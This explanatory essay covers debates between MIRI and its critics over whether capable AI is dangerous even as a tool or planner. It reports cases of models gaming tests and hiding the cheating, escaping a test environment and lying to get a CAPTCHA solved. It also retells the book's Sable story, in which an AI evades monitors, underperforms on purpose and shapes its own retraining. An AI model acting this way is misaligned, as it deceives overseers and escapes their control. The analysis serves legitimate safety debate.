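# Yudkowsky and MIRI on whether AI is dangerous because of its capability or because of the autonomy it is given

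## What is the claim, and what does it deny?

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Both hold that an AI able to solve hard enough problems is dangerous even if people only let it answer questions or write plans. They think withholding tools and permissions from such a system removes much less of the danger than it seems to.

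They set out this view in three main texts. The first is a set of dialogues between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, held in a chat channel in September 2021 with Soares as moderator. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the general problem-solving ability of people, would kill everyone. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a long online supplement of questions and answers.

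Yudkowsky asked readers of the dialogues not to treat any point in them as his main argument. He had been answering whatever the other person doubted, and would have argued about different things with someone else.

### Capability and granted autonomy

A system's capability is what it can do if someone sets it to a task, regardless of what its operators allow. Its granted autonomy is the permissions, tools, access and unsupervised running time that its operators give it.

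Suppose a company sells one language model in two forms. In the chat version, a user describes an unpaid invoice, the model drafts a stiff email to the customer, and the user decides whether to send it. In the agent version, a surrounding program gives the model an email account, access to the user's accounting records and permission to run overnight. The model drafts the same email and the program sends it. Both versions use the same trained model. Only the software around it and the access it has are different. The company could turn the first product into the second in an afternoon, whereas making the model itself more or less capable would usually require more training.

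Many people first think that an AI's safety depends on the access it is given. On this view, a system is safe no matter how capable it is, as long as it only advises and people decide. This is reasonable, because people already treat clever human advisers this way, and operators can see and control the safeguard.

### Karnofsky's "tool AI" and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out a careful early version of this view while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. The software as a whole is not designed to maximise any quantity, so tricking people would serve no goal.

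Karnofsky then wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed data set *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculating from the executing, so they can leave the executing out. IBM's question-answering system Watson could play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in "agent mode", or it could just list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

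He distinguished this proposal from the older idea of an "oracle", which he took to be an AI with its own goals that people confine to answering questions. A tool in his sense has no motives that would need confining. He wanted tools because he thought superhuman agents were too dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the design of a supposedly friendly one before switching it on.

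Yudkowsky replied later that year. He allowed that a planner of this kind might be the right thing to build, but he denied that it avoids the hard part of the problem, because he thought both of Karnofsky's steps hide much of the difficulty. Software can find a good route through a road network with a textbook algorithm, but nobody can list all the possible plans for curing a disease and score each one. A machine that produces good plans therefore has to invent them, and which plans it finds will depend on how its search works as well as on *P*. The summary is no easier. If someone asks why the chess program Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, its users may have no way to check that it will.

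Designers might respond by scoring the machine on how accurate a picture its users come away with. But the machine would then be choosing its words by their effects on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

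That example is an objection to a badly chosen score more than to tools. On a strict reading, Karnofsky's machine has no score for its report at all; it prints the results of a calculation in a fixed format. For very difficult plans, though, the printout may be unreadable, and any attempt to make it readable by optimising the explanation brings Yudkowsky's objection back. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed to say precisely how much safety comes from having a person approve each suggestion, which is roughly what he and Karnofsky disagreed about.

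They also disagreed about how software normally works. Karnofsky thought nearly all of it runs as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that most code acts without human approval because waiting for a person would take too long, as when computers reallocate memory, cars correct skids and trading programs place orders. Each foresaw part of what happened. Chat assistants came first, and developers then connected the same models to tools and let them act.

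### Goals, intelligence and intermediate steps

Yudkowsky begins *AGI Ruin* by assuming that his readers already know and accept two ideas. The standard academic statement of both is *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it in *Orthogonality*, a page of their book's supplement. Their example is a mind that could work out how to make enormous numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough. The calculation does not depend on the payment, so another mind could have the same calculation wired directly to action and make the cubes without pay. That second mind might also get full marks in a written ethics exam, since a mind can know which action is most moral without acting on that knowledge.

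The thesis would be false if a mind that wanted such things for their own sake had to be less intelligent than one that was only paid to produce them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to build, gives the example that a mind might fail to notice that paperclips are pointless only if its self-reflection were defective. Few critics rely on this objection. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premise he denied, Caplan (2016) complained about the jargon but readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

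The thesis is also modest. It concerns which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that it has no bearing on how hard it is to give an AI any particular goal.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. A machine built to make cubes and a machine built to prove theorems will both get further with more computers and money, and neither can make progress once someone has switched it off. Yudkowsky's short version, which Caplan quotes, is about an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

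Neither thesis shows that an AI will have a goal. Orthogonality allows the goal to be almost anything, and convergence describes what follows once there is one. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the papers people sent him as proof assumed, sometimes in their definition of AI, that the machine would pursue a goal. The complaint is fair against these two theses taken alone, because a system that only answers questions might have no goals for them to apply to.

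### Three claims

Yudkowsky and Soares fill that gap in two ways, and they also argue that people cannot simply avoid the dangerous kind of system. They do not present these claims as a set, and a reader can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

**The danger lies in strong search for effective plans, whoever carries them out.** Search here means finding, among many possible outputs, those whose results score high on some measure. Yudkowsky told Ngo that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once it is strong enough. On this reading, instrumental convergence is a fact about plans and holds even if the machine has no motives. If getting rid of the operators would lead to more paperclips, a thorough enough search for ways to get paperclips will tend to find plans that get rid of the operators. A person who follows such a plan without understanding it brings about the same result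 as a machine that executes it. This claim contradicts Karnofsky most directly, because Yudkowsky accepts his premise of a machine without wants and still considers the machine dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that **training an AI to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it pursue goals**, even if nobody set out to build something with goals. They use the word "want" only for behaviour, as they explain in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3*: a system wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Whether it feels anything is a separate matter. In *The Road to Wanting*, they say a thermostat does something slightly like wanting, because it keeps a room within a narrow range of temperatures under quite varied conditions, but it does not predict the consequences of what it does or search through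 possible actions. They claim that training on hard tasks pushes an AI well beyond what a thermostat does.

If that is right, people alone no longer decide how much autonomy an AI has, because a system that steers around obstacles may also steer around a missing permission. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists several dangerous cases, including an AI that its makers have explicitly authorised to build molecular machinery. The next AI on the list has no such authorisation, but it gets onto the internet anyway and pays a person to mix the ingredients.

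**AI weak enough to be passively safe cannot prevent others from building dangerous AI.** "Passively safe" means too weak to do catastrophic harm even if its aims are wrong. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is passively safe but can't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Unlike the other two claims, this one is mostly about competition between developers, so political change could make it false even if we learned nothing new about AI.

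Someone who believes the claim about search but not the one about training would expect AIs to have no aims of their own but would still want experts to check every ambitious plan line by line. Someone who believes only the claim about training would fear agents but might trust a pure planner, which is close to Karnofsky's position. Someone who accepts both claims but thinks governments could restrain every developer could adopt the obvious policy of building only weak systems.

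### What Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim

Yudkowsky and MIRI do not claim that a safe design is impossible. Yudkowsky's usual image is "a textbook from one hundred years in the future" that contains all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. (He sets a low bar for "aligned" here and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.) As an example of such a simple idea, he gives a small change in the design of neural networks. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that carries training signals badly through many layers. The replacement that works much better is just max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. He fears that people will still be using the equivalent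 of sigmoids when they face the first AI capable of killing everyone, and that they won't get a second try.

When Ngo summarized Yudkowsky in 2021 as predicting that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky corrected this to say that they were not on course to be good enough, given what people were doing. He added that his model of intelligence rules out "very very little", and that his claims are about what the easiest methods are liable to produce first. So a proof that some safe and very capable design exists would not refute him, but evidence that ordinary training keeps producing such systems would count heavily against him.

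They also do not hold that every capable model is already lethal. Ngo observed that AI could beat humans at quite a few tasks without search abilities general enough even to attempt a takeover, and Yudkowsky agreed at once. The 2025 book is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and it states that AI had not reached that level. The argument therefore depends on a threshold, which *AGI Ruin* describes only by examples, such as being smart enough to design molecular machinery or to treat people as manipulable mechanisms.

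Yudkowsky accepts that permissions matter. During the dialogues, Soares pointed out on behalf of sceptical listeners that a system that describes plans is not the same as one that executes them. Yudkowsky answered, "That is in fact a difference!", but added that the first system was only one line of code away from the second. In *AGI Ruin*, he also says that a powerful system needs access to the world, through some "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", before it can do harm. But he thinks that for an AI much smarter than people, just producing outputs that humans look at would probably be enough. An AI adviser would be useless without that much access, because nobody would see its advice.

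## Would an AI that only answers questions or writes plans be safe?

Ngo began his September 2021 dialogues with Yudkowsky by proposing something close to Karnofsky's tool AI. He thought people might build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less "agentic". By "agentic" he meant roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He expected an AI trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. His evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a fair amount of reasoning but became incoherent when it ran for long.

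He also argued from evolution that people may have both understanding and ambition for reasons that don't apply to machines. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for power within a tribe, but evolution didn't select them for doing physics. An AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be much easier to build than one that good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but he thought that anyone who doesn't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how good an AI can get at science without also getting good at taking over the world.

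### Some answers are more dangerous to produce than others

Yudkowsky did not think all intellectual work was equally risky. From what he told Ngo, his ranking runs roughly as follows, from safest to most dangerous:

1. Proving theorems in a formal language. A program can check the proof, so nobody has to understand it or be persuaded by it, and the theorem need not describe anything on Earth. Human mathematicians do pursue goals, such as proving one result on the way to another. Yudkowsky thought a fixed outer program might supply that direction, as in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. He found it plausible that a superhuman prover could work without agency.
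2. Science on data that the AI had no part in producing, such as records from a particle collider that other people built and ran. The AI now has to form hypotheses about the real world, and people have to judge its answers.
3. Science with its own experiments. To choose an experiment, the AI must search for a set-up whose consequences will tell two hypotheses apart, and that is already planning.
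4. Engineering in the open world. His usual example was designing nanosystems, machines built at the scale of molecules. He called this "lethally dangerous", because an AI that understands the subject well enough to do the job can also easily find ways to do great harm.
5. Writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. An AI that models people this well has most of what it needs to manipulate them. Yudkowsky thought AI would need both skills to solve alignment, which was the job Ngo most wanted to give it.

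Ngo replied that these are matters of degree, since some physics is barely different from pure mathematics. An AI might reason about its effects on the world well enough to run experiments for a few days, then fail after a month because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky thought the important thing was whether a system had the ability at all. If someone in the 16th century could make one mRNA vaccine, making a million would not be much harder. He also doubted that limits set in training would hold. The language model Transformer-XL had trained, as he remembered it, on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and still worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase.

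Under this ranking, the danger of an AI that only answers questions depends heavily on the questions, and people might be able to use at least one superhuman ability safely.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky expects skill at science to bring other skills, and he used an analogy to explain why. It is very hard to train an AI to drive red cars well without coming very close to one that drives blue cars well, even if it never sees a blue car. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to improve its score, will find patterns for steering and braking that work for either colour. Developers can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still be able to. He repeated the analogy in item 8 of *AGI Ruin*.

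His main evidence was human history. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at things like chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. People can design cars although no part of the brain evolved for it. He also pointed to GPT-3. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, but GPT-3 generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

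Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because we tend to lump human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything that sees also hears.

The analogy looks stronger than it is because a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. Predicting the shape of a protein and talking an operator out of a shutdown may have far less in common than driving two cars of different colours. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is very good at a hard scientific problem but cannot hold a conversation. Yudkowsky had expected superintelligences to solve protein folding, but he admitted he could not have predicted that a system with so little general intelligence would do it by 2021. He said that if designing nanosystems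 were the same kind of problem, people could maybe do it safely with AlphaFold 3, but he didn't think it was. Neither of them had a way to measure how similar two tasks are.

### A planner for hypothetical problems

On 8 September, Ngo asked about a system that writes plans for people to review but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show. If developers train it on human approval, it will search for plans that get people to press "approve", and deceiving them is one way to do that. Even if the developers avoid this problem and the plans achieve the stated goal, a plan might include a DNA sequence for a laboratory to make. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype that sequence into an email instead of letting the machine send it.

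Ngo then proposed a cleaner version, in which the planner takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan that leads from one to the other. Its operators give it a hypothetical situation. The plan would work if that situation were real, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had three worries:

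- Training on made-up problems might not produce a system that cares only about made-up problems. Natural selection rewarded people for leaving descendants, and it didn't produce people who think only about that.
- An output that would kill or corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real people who read it.
- Somebody could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation. Nothing inside the planner would change, but it would now be producing plans for the actual world, including any steps against the operators that would help those plans succeed.

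The last worry is the most serious, because it doesn't require anything to go wrong in training. People will mostly want plans for situations that closely match their own. A hospital that wants fewer infections, for example, will describe its own wards. Much of the planner's work would therefore be on real problems, even if they were called something else.

### The outcome pump

To show that the danger does not depend on a mind with motives, Yudkowsky described a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no beliefs or desires, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, some of its outputs will kill them. Yudkowsky called this "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers". Ngo recognised the machine as close to the "outcome pump" in Yudkowsky's earlier writing, a device that picks a future in which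 a set result happens and does whatever leads there.

He got the idea while writing an unpublished story about a time loop that had to be consistent with itself. The loop killed the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise have shut it down.

A real AI would be much weaker than the pump, which could pick winning lottery numbers. The pump also considers every possible future by definition, while a real planner considers only those its search reaches. The thought experiment makes a good case that unlimited search could be deadly even without motives, but it doesn't show how much search would be dangerous.

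### Soares on plans and oranges

In notes he added after the second conversation, Soares wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, the consequentialism is "in the plan, not the cognition". His example is a document that describes how to become rich and admired by founding a company. Most such documents would fail. One that works nearly every time someone follows it, whatever competitors do, must include ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps by analysing rivals' psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. Those instructions would work equally well whether a person, a program or a time machine had produced them.

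Soares compared a plan like this to a laser that refocuses in fog and corrects for mirrors so that it still hits a distant target. Operators' attempts to switch an AI off or change its aim are like more fog and mirrors. The operators want a plan that overcomes all interference except their own, which Soares thinks is an unnatural thing to ask for.

He used fruit to explain what it means for a plan to work against itself. One step trades 5 oranges for 2 apples, and a later step trades the 2 apples for 4 oranges, so each round ends with one fewer orange. Someone who starts with 20 oranges has 4 left after sixteen rounds, which is too few to trade again.

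To avoid losses like this, a plan has to trade things off at consistent rates. If one step gives up 5 oranges for 2 apples, another can't give up 2 apples for fewer than 5 oranges unless the plan gains something else that makes up the difference. The same applies to money, time and risk. If a plan never wastes any of them, its choices fit a single scale of value, called a utility function, as if they were made by someone who wanted certain things to certain degrees. This is why Soares and Yudkowsky say that effective plans look goal-directed.

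Consistency doesn't determine what the scale is, though. Two apples could be worth 5 oranges or 500, and both fruits could be valuable only as food for workers in a paperclip factory. This is why Soares worries. If a plan is clever enough to force history into a narrow course, he can be fairly confident that it aims at something, but not about what that is. A plan also needs a very wide reach before its consistency becomes frightening, since a bakery's weekly order can be perfectly free of waste and threaten nobody.

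### Ngo's replies

Ngo accepted that a good planner has to reason about consequences, but he said that a consequentialist also uses this skill to choose actions that achieve its own goals. A planner that answers the question it was given is different from an AI that chooses its words to get its operators to do something. Either could produce a deadly plan, but only the second might have a reason to interfere while people examined it.

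Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that having people examine an AI's plans would provide some safety. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Systems that only state plans would therefore have to be more intelligent than systems that can act on their own before they became that dangerous, and people might get what they need from them first. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought that plans strong enough to save the world would be impossible to check, like megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place, and that an AI with weaker plans would be no more useful than a rock. This leaves out plans that people could check but would never have found, and the underlying disagreement was about how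 much those plans could achieve.

Ngo then asked whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He suggested that letting it output only a short, high-level description might help. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. The share would have to be so small that it never finished the thought. As for short outputs, he said he could write a one-line program that told Ngo to go and save the world, which would be safe but useless. Finding any short plan worth having would still take a dangerous amount of thought.

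The 1% is lethal only if the AI is so capable that a small part of its thinking can defeat people. Ngo was discussing systems only somewhat beyond human ability, and he thought these might be far from the ideal planner, as humans are. Human goals, rules and styles of reasoning vary a lot between cultures, and training could push early AIs away from the ideal in ways that developers choose.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky spoke again the following week, Ngo compared this to an earlier mistake. Yudkowsky had once strongly emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter, but deep learning then made AI much more capable without it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had missed this, but said his argument had been about what happens after an AI gets smart enough. Ngo also asked which new predictions from the theory behind consequentialism had come true. Yudkowsky offered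 everyday ones, such as that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them making money. Ngo found this unsatisfying, with some reason, since Yudkowsky himself counted only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, humans and natural selection, and neither shows how closely an early AI will match the theory.

Soares thought much of Ngo's hope depended on a "half-capable" period between AIs that memorise shallow patterns and AIs that plan like lasers. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a period but said it was compatible with his view.

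### The objection from chess

In the paraphrased dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, John Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and most ways of doing that are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so a plan chosen only because it works is unlikely to respect them. Someone who asked an oracle for 100 plans and read them all carefully might not find a good one.

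Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, which ranged from beating a chess grandmaster, through solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics) and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. Wentworth's argument has the same form for every task, but it clearly fails for chess. Chess programs search through huge numbers of moves, judge them by their consequences and beat the best humans without having any aims beyond the board. Ngo asked what makes curing cancer more like conquering the galaxy than like chess.

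Several commenters answered that chess is cut off from the world. A chess program considers only legal moves, and people can say exactly what counts as winning. One commenter imagined an oracle that also knows about the world outside chess and looks for the surest way to win. It tells the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair, and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would do better. But a less agentic one can already play very well, so he wasn't confident that training for good play would produce a system that resorts to blackmail. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world. He also asked why danger should start at one level of difficulty and not at twice or ten times that level, and nobody could give him a threshold.

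Another commenter argued that some plans are too big to write in advance, because a complete plan for a research project would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment. An oracle would have to recommend running some other reasoning system that adapts as it goes, or ask its users to come back after each step. The first option only moves the danger to the other system. With the second, the users approve each step without seeing the whole plan, and the oracle is close to being an agent that acts through people. This seems similar to the Madrid chess story, except that no blackmail is needed, because the work itself requires users to keep consulting the oracle. The commenter conceded that curing cancer might not be such a project, since enough fast trial and error could work.

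### Scientist AI and Aguirre's "Tool AI"

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop Ngo's idea in much more detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think an AI needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky fears. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very few ways of acting and no goals. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other would estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true.

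For any consistent question, the theories and data determine a single correct probability, so a system that always gave it could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Forecasts are a problem because publishing one can change the result. Several different election forecasts, for example, might each come true if voters saw them. The operators can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Contradictory questions are also a problem. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*, so if *X* is impossible, the formula gives 0/0 and any answer is allowed. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden long-term aim to persist.

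This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's question about how a system chooses what to show people. It also addresses his worry that a planner trained on hypothetical problems might come to care about real ones, because the training never rewards the system for changing anything in the world. But the guarantee holds only for a perfectly trained system, which real networks will only approximate.

The design offers much less protection against dangerous plans. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, and that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and reporting the result. This is Ngo's hypothetical planner, given the real world as its input. They would have a second copy of the system estimate the chance of harm and block answers that are too risky, and they also want laws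 and security measures. They hope to use the system to design experiments, which Yudkowsky considered more dangerous than studying existing data.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a related view in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants nobody to build systems with all three. He worries least about systems with only one, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is very capable but only at Go. He thinks systems with two are more useful but would need a lot of careful management. If a system acts autonomously, he wants its makers to state the probability that it will fail and justify that number, ideally with a mathematical proof.

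Aguirre's narrow systems are an answer to the red-car argument, because an AI that never learns about people is not one small step away from manipulating them. Yudkowsky agrees that such systems are possible but doubts that they are the easiest way to get very powerful results. Aguirre would also allow "oracles" that are smart and general but passive. Yudkowsky disagrees more directly here, because he thinks intelligence and generality are enough to make the answers to hard questions dangerous. But Aguirre says only that such tools are "probably manageable" while they remain about as powerful as the best systems when he was writing, so he is relying on limited capability as well as the lack of autonomy.

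## Does getting good at hard tasks make an AI pursue goals?

Scientist AI and Aguirre's passive oracles would work only if developers can make an AI very capable without giving it goals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary training can produce such an AI. In chapter 3 of their 2025 book and its online supplement, they argue that wanting, which they define by behaviour, is a large part of what makes a system good at hard tasks.

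### From thermostats to street maps

They start with a thermostat. If its thermometer gets stuck at 67°F, it will run the heater forever, because it can't predict that the room should have warmed up by now.

The golden digger wasp can be more flexible. She kills a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and checks inside before pulling it in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that he moved the cricket a few inches away during the check forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and checked again. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. That wasp behaved more like something with an aim, because she dropped a routine that had failed and found another way to the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can read a wasp's neurons,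 and she may only have been following a slightly better rule.

A beaver probably goes further. They speculate that its brain can hold an aim, such as stopping a leak, and some picture of what adding a branch would do. If the first twigs are rotten and break, the beaver can expect similar twigs to break, so it can fetch different ones.

Their last example compares two drivers. One memorises turns, such as "sharp left at the gas station", and the other learns the street map. A town with 50 addresses has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible trips between addresses, and the first driver has to learn each one separately. The second needs only the map and a way to search it, and can also get around a closed road.

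In training, memorised routines score well when the tasks are few and similar. As tasks become more varied and more things go wrong, gradient descent increasingly favours keeping a model of the world, predicting where different actions would lead and choosing one with a good predicted result. This can happen gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if planning helped only at the human level, mice would never have evolved bigger brains than spiders.

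This explains well why training would produce planning, but it is less convincing about goals, because the same planning ability can serve many different goals. A taxi driver, for example, uses the same map to take each passenger where they want to go. Animals may have lasting goals of their own partly because nobody was assigning them any, whereas developers train AIs to accept a new goal with every request.

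### "Just tools" and passive AIs

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea that an AI is just a tool if its user sets all its goals. They say that developers grow AIs by training them and so already get behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes "passed" programming tests by returning the exact values the tests expected, or by changing the tests. Some users said it also hid the cheating in other files. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. An earlier OpenAI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

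The Claude example is the most useful of these because it suggests how an AI could acquire an aim slightly different from the intended one. Developers wanted working programs, but training rewarded any that passed the tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them. This is a reason to expect that people will choose to build agents, but it doesn't show that a capable AI has to be one.

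Developers could instead try to train an AI that does only what users ask. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to lazy people. Many lazy people compete hard for resources in a board game, and few have ever had an easy way to make a billion dollars or get servants cleverer and more driven than themselves. Their laziness may come from a lack of easy options, and an AI gains options as it becomes more capable.

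They also think making an AI passive makes it less useful. When some AIs acted a bit lazy, companies retrained them to push harder. An AI meant to develop a new medicine has to keep going when an approach fails, and it is hard to train that persistence without also training a more general drive.

They also don't think anyone can reliably train a particular temperament into an AI. xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, probably because of instructions to show diversity. Both cases show that companies have poor control over the side effects of their instructions. But neither model showed a persistent drive, so these cases are weak evidence about whether useful AIs can be passive.

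### Soares and Christiano on two kinds of wanting

By 2023, critics were asking when people who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds, since language models didn't seem to want much. Soares replied that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact. By "wanting", he means only that a system keeps returning to its target when it meets obstacles. Long projects run into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a system must do this to complete them.

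He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals.

He then claimed that although an AI that is good at long tasks must pursue some target, that target need not be the one its developers trained it for. He admitted he was giving even less argument for this claim than for his first. Like Yudkowsky, he cited natural selection, which favored people who left descendants but produced people who invented birth control.

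Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. Suppose a user asks a model how to get *X*, and it suggests good methods and adapts them when obstacles come up. By Soares's definition, the model wants *X*. But if the next user asks for *Y*, it will work just as well towards *Y*, so people can control what it pursues by changing the prompt. Arguments for catastrophe also need an AI whose aims people can't set or test and which would undermine their safety measures. Christiano thought Soares's case got most of its force from switching between the two senses.

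Christiano did expect more capable AIs to be more likely to want things in the dangerous sense. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that usually comes with it. But he saw no special link between wanting things and being able to do long tasks. AIs were getting better at long tasks, so he thought Soares should already be changing his mind to some extent. He asked for an example of a task that an AI couldn't do without wanting things.

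One defender offered a test Soares had suggested elsewhere, in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1991 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the next models to come up with the answers researchers later proposed, which avoid listing human values directly. This would test original thought more than persistence, so it doesn't really answer Christiano's question. The participants also had no agreed way to measure whether a system was still "tool-like", which made it hard for them to bet on the outcome.

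Another critic described how training might produce an AI that succeeds at long projects without having long-term goals. In the critic's example, an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates each hour of work by how much it seems to help. The AI might learn only to do work that the rater likes, just as an employee can do a good job without caring about the company's ten-year plan. This AI might also perform worse than one trained on final results, and nobody knew by how much.

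Soares's defenders replied that an AI whose aims come from its prompt still has aims. They agreed such an AI would be fairly safe if people could also read its reasoning, but doubted this would last once developers relied more on training that rewards success. They also said people should look at the whole system, since a program that repeatedly queries a goal-free model for the next step may pursue a target very persistently.

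After this exchange, Soares's first claim looks right but modest. An AI that completes long tasks keeps returning to a target while it works on them, almost by definition. That doesn't mean it will keep the target when its users change their minds, or that it will ignore limits they set. Whether it does either depends on the effects of training in practice, and by 2026 there was much more evidence about those effects.

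### Sable and the mathematics of 2026

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, a new AI that starts out working on mathematics. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 graphics processors for 16 hours and gives it hard problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its thinking, because its training on games and hard problems strengthened those habits.

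After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer reliably detect thoughts about escape. Sable has no internet access, but Galvanic will use the night's successes for further training. Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving problems so that this training will build them into later copies. It proves some modest theorems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and release Sable to customers, whose copies begin to work together. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies out.

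Nobody gives Sable the goal of escaping. It comes from the habits that made Sable good at its work, as chapter 3 would predict.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November, and neither result led to anything like Sable's takeover.

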